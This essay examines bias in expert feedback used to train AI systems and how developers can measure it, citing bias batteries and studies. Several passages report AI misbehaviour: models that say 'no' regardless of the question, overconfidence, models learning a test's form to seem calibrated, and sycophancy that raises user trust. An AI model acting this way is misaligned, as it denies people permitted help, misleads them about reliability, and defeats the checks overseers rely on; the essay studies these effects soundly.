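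Philosophers and AI researchers have given several reasons not to take people's choices at face value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) says that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, and that their preferences adapt to their circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences revealed by choices are not enough, and lists informed preferences, interests and values among the alternatives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic at all. Leaving preferences alone may not be neutral either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form preferences partly through using a system, so the system can satisfy them by shaping what people want.

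These arguments show that a choice can be a poor guide, but they don't justify any particular correction. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes paternalism as unjustified when someone limits another person's options to those he thinks are best for her, without meeting the burden of justification this requires. This can happen when a designer tries to help people without understanding their goals. A developer who treats every preference for caution as a bias would make that mistake.

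The objection is weaker against correcting experts than against correcting users. A user who rates replies to his own messages is saying what he wants for himself, whereas a physician who rates medical answers is giving a professional opinion about what will help patients, who suffer if she is wrong. Correcting her false belief about a risk is no more insulting than a second opinion. Overriding her view that patients deserve frankness is different, because that is a value judgement and the developer has no special authority over it.

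A developer can go back to the experts to test whether a correction anticipates what they would say themselves or overrides their values. Suppose the detector has flagged 2,000 choices. The developer draws 100 of them at random, shows each expert the relevant evidence, and asks her to judge again. If the experts reverse 80, the correction is mostly anticipating their judgement. If they reverse only 20, the detector is probably overriding their values, or they share a belief that the evidence did not shift, and the developer should find out which before training on the corrected data. Some experts will change their answers merely because they are asked twice, so the sample should also include unflagged choices, not marked as such, to measure how often that happens.

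## Checking whether the trained system inherited the bias

Screening or correcting experts' judgements is worthwhile only if it makes the trained system less biased, which a developer can test directly in two ways. The first test checks for bias with pairs of questions that differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether an outcome is described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. The second is a calibration test like the ones for experts, with new seed questions. It should cover both the confidence the system states as a number and the confidence its wording conveys, because training can change one without the other.

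### Two copies of one starting model

Running both tests before and after training shows how much the system has changed, but not which part of the training changed it. To find out what the screening did, developers can train two copies of the same starting model, one on the screened judgements and one on the unscreened ones, and keep everything else the same. If screening removed a fifth of the judgements, developers should also remove a random fifth from the unscreened set. Otherwise the copies could differ because one was trained on more data.

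The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| System | Biased answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| Copy trained on unscreened judgements | 40% | 84% | 71% | 13 points |
| Copy trained on screened judgements | 30% | 76% | 71% | 5 points |

Before training on the experts' judgements, the model gave biased answers 25% of the time. Training on the unscreened judgements raised that share by 15 percentage points, and screening prevented 10 points of that increase. The other 5 may come from biased judgements that the screening missed, or from something else in the training.

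If each copy answered 300 questions, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/300 + 0.3 × 0.7/300), or about 3.9 points, so the 95% interval is about 2 to 18 points. Screening probably helped, but the benefit may be large or almost nothing. Giving both copies the same 300 questions narrows the interval without requiring more answers. Suppose both copies go wrong on 70 questions, only the unscreened copy on another 50, and only the screened copy on another 20. The totals are still 40% and 30%, but the interval is now about 5 to 15 points.

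These intervals account only for chance in the choice of questions, but training also involves chance. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned models, which means training them further after pretraining, the first stage of learning from a large body of text. They did this three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the order of the examples. Some biases were stable, but others were near zero in one run and much higher in another.

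Suppose the share of biased answers varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run of each copy, the interval of 2 to 18 widens to about −3 to 23, and the developer can no longer rule out that screening did nothing. With five runs of each, it narrows to about 1 to 19. Few developers would train a large model ten times for this, so they may have to run the comparison on a smaller model and hope the result also holds for the large one.

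### A battery of thirty biases

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tests for 30 biases, chosen mainly by how often they appear in management research. It tests each bias in 200 business situations, with five variations of each, for a total of 30,000 test cases.

Every case has a control version and a treatment version. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses what share of a budget to spend on a promotion, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version first asks whether she intends to spend more than 87%. The model answers the two versions separately, and in its simplest form the score is

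score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias people usually show. Scores run from −1 to 1. On a seven-point scale, answers of 4 and 6 score 0.33 or −0.33. Answers of 1 and 3 are equally far apart but score 0.67 or −0.67, so the score depends partly on the answers' position on the scale.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers and found each of the 30 biases in at least some of them. Anchoring scores averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.67. Neither a model's size nor its general ability clearly predicted how biased it was. One of the smallest models had a surprisingly low bias score, but it failed to pick any option in 33% of cases, so the low score probably reflects confusion.

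The paper's summary figure for each model mixes bias with noise because it averages the scores without their signs. On this measure, the 20 models get between 0.32 and 0.41. A program that picks answers at random gets 0.54, even though its average signed score on each bias is about zero, as it should be. A developer comparing two copies should average the signed scores for each bias separately and expect one or two false alarms among 30 biases tested at the 5% level.

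The 30 biases include optimism bias and the planning fallacy, which are related to overconfidence, but not overconfidence itself, so a calibration test is also useful. The business setting also limits what the results show. A system that avoids anchoring when it sets a marketing budget may still anchor when it estimates a dose, so a developer with medical data would need to write medical cases. Malberg and colleagues designed their templates so that others can write cases for new fields, but they have not tested the templates at scale outside management.

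Scores also depend on how the questions are worded and formatted. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found that more detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9% but made one worse by up to 8.8%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold. Tests before and after training should therefore use the same formats, preferably several, since training might change how a model responds to a label without changing its bias.

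A fixed set of test questions also becomes less useful over time. In *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin argue that once a test becomes a target, models may learn its form, for example by using uncertain language while remaining badly calibrated. They recommend varying the questions and generating new ones. Malberg and colleagues ask people not to train models on their dataset. A developer who used part of a question set to screen the experts' judgements should keep the rest for testing the system.

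Even a real fall in bias scores may not mean better decisions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people routinely and often successfully rely on biases and mental shortcuts, and suggests judging each one by how well it works in practice. This objection is partly convincing for loss aversion, but it is hard to apply to a system that changes its advice when the same outcome is given as a death rate instead of a survival rate.

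### Where a model's biases come from

*Instructed to Bias* (2023), an earlier paper by Itzhak and others, examined three biases:

- the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive;
- the certainty effect, which is overvaluing a sure outcome compared with a probable one;
- belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

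Models showed stronger biases after instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on example requests and answers. The models may have learned these biases from the answers, many of which were written by people, or the tuning may have brought out biases they had already picked up in pretraining.

In the 2025 paper, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the biases came from the instruction data or from pretraining. They took two models, OLMo and T5, whose biases differed after instruction tuning, and tuned each one separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every copy. Copies tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the instruction data caused them, while copies of the same starting model should have similar biases if pretraining did.

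The results supported the second prediction better than the first. The copies were scored from −1 to 1 on how well they formed groups. They scored 0.104 when grouped by starting model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. All three scores are low, so the groups overlap considerably, but the same pattern appeared in outside developers' tuned versions of two other models.

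In one belief-bias test, both models scored close to zero before tuning. After each was tuned on its own data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the data, most copies of each model still showed bias in that model's original direction. This may mean that tuning made the bias visible but pretraining largely determined its direction.

Screening the feedback can remove the bias that expert judgements would have added, but not the bias already in the starting model. In the invented example, feedback with no preference either way would leave biased answers at 25%. To lower that figure, raters have to favour the sound answer on questions that provoke the bias. By the reward-gap algebra, raters who choose the sound answer 62% of the time would reduce it to about 11% at an optimisation strength of 2. It also makes sense to run the battery on several candidate starting models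 before paying for any expert's time.

Itzhak and colleagues did not vary preference pairs, so their results do not show how much bias RLHF adds, which is the question that matters most here. Their data were mainly demonstrations, and their main experiment used models that are now old and a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

### Systems more biased than people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to language models and to three samples of between 285 and 491 people. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, usually endorsing inaction over action. Most models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias that people lacked. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help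 while you are on an important call. A model may say no both to leaving the call and to staying on it.

In dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A developer who had tested only questions where the altruistic option required no action would have concluded that the models were extraordinarily altruistic.

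*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version with pretraining alone and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. Fine-tuning therefore looks more responsible here than it did in the work by Itzhak and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because the biases differ and chatbot tuning usually includes preference feedback. But the comparison covers only one family of models and does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the rest of the chatbot tuning. Because biases may have different origins, a developer should test the starting model for each one.

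Maier told Dolan that human ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. A rater normally sees only one wording of a question, and a cautious "no" can look sensible each time. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the answers to both wordings.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for overconfidence in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They used yes-or-no reasoning questions, generated so that they were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. People recruited online got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. The five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people, so the difficulty of the questions does not explain the difference in overconfidence.

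The gap between people and the models was widest where the models were less sure. People who were completely certain were right 81% of the time, so they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were at full confidence. But people who were 50% confident were right 54% of the time, while for GPT-4o and o1, each 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. A little doubt from such a model is therefore a much stronger warning than it sounds. If the model is right 83% of the time when it states 100%, it would be right only about 58% of the time when it states 90%.

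In these studies, an "amplified" bias is one that is stronger in the model than in members of the public. Neither study measured the people whose judgements trained the models, so neither can show that training produced a stronger bias than those people had. Showing that would require paired training runs.

The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were relatively unbiased judges, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested still gave hedged answers lower scores. Sun and colleagues mention separate work of theirs in which newer and larger models showed weaker framing effects, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off. None of these studies repeated the moral dilemmas or the confidence questions on current systems, so the figures for GPT-4o are no substitute for measuring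 the system a developer is about to release. Such measurement is affordable, as Malberg and colleagues spent $793.55 on access to models in their whole project.

### Raters who have used the system

Developers often collect feedback in several rounds. By the second round, the raters may have spent weeks working with the system trained on feedback from the first, and may have picked up its biases.

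Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed that a trained system can inherit human bias. People saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

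Noise in the labels explains much of the increase. The researchers retrained the network on labels with the same small lean but different amounts of random error:

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Lean towards "sad" in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| The participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
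| Random, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the labels contain no information about the faces, so the network does best by answering "sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. When a system has to give a single answer, random error among experts can therefore amplify a small shared bias. Giving the experts clearer cases, or more time for each one, would limit this effect even if the bias remained.

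A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their minds. Beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In their first answers on each trial, this rose to 56.3% while they worked with the network and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and were not merely deferring to it. People who worked with other people's answers showed no such increase. In the first group, who had no partner, the initial lean had faded with practice.

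Judging faces at a glance is very different from reading a medical answer, and a specialist with firm views might resist the system's influence. The experiment also covers only one turn of the loop, since Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on judgements from the people the first had influenced. They expect small errors to compound over repeated turns, but they are extrapolating from that single turn. The loop also needs an initial bias, and they report that working with an accurate system improved people's judgements.

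Sun and colleagues provide closer evidence on overconfidence. Participants who saw a model's answer and could revise their own became more accurate by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose even more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's stated confidence. The whole effect came from people who had been less sure of their answers, so experts are probably most at risk on hard questions.

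Outside the laboratory, the size of the influence varies. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people in one study were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* reports that accurate chatbot answers about history shifted readers' opinions only modestly.

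Screening the experts before the first round therefore tested them before they had used the system. If their preference for a biased answer has since risen from 53% to 56%, the log-odds that determine the reward gap have doubled, from 0.12 to 0.24. New seed questions before each round would catch a change in calibration. To catch a change in preferences, the developer can include some pairs from the first round in the second, unmarked, and give the same pairs to a few experts who have never used the system. If the regular raters now judge these pairs differently, and their new judgments agree less with the newcomers' than their first-round judgments do, the system has probably influenced them.

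Higher ratings in a later round are poor evidence that the system has improved. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science*, by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers increase users' trust in a system and their preference for it. The developer should also rerun the battery, because each round starts from the system the last one produced. The 30% share of biased answers after the first round is the starting share for the second, and the same small lean among the raters would raise it again.
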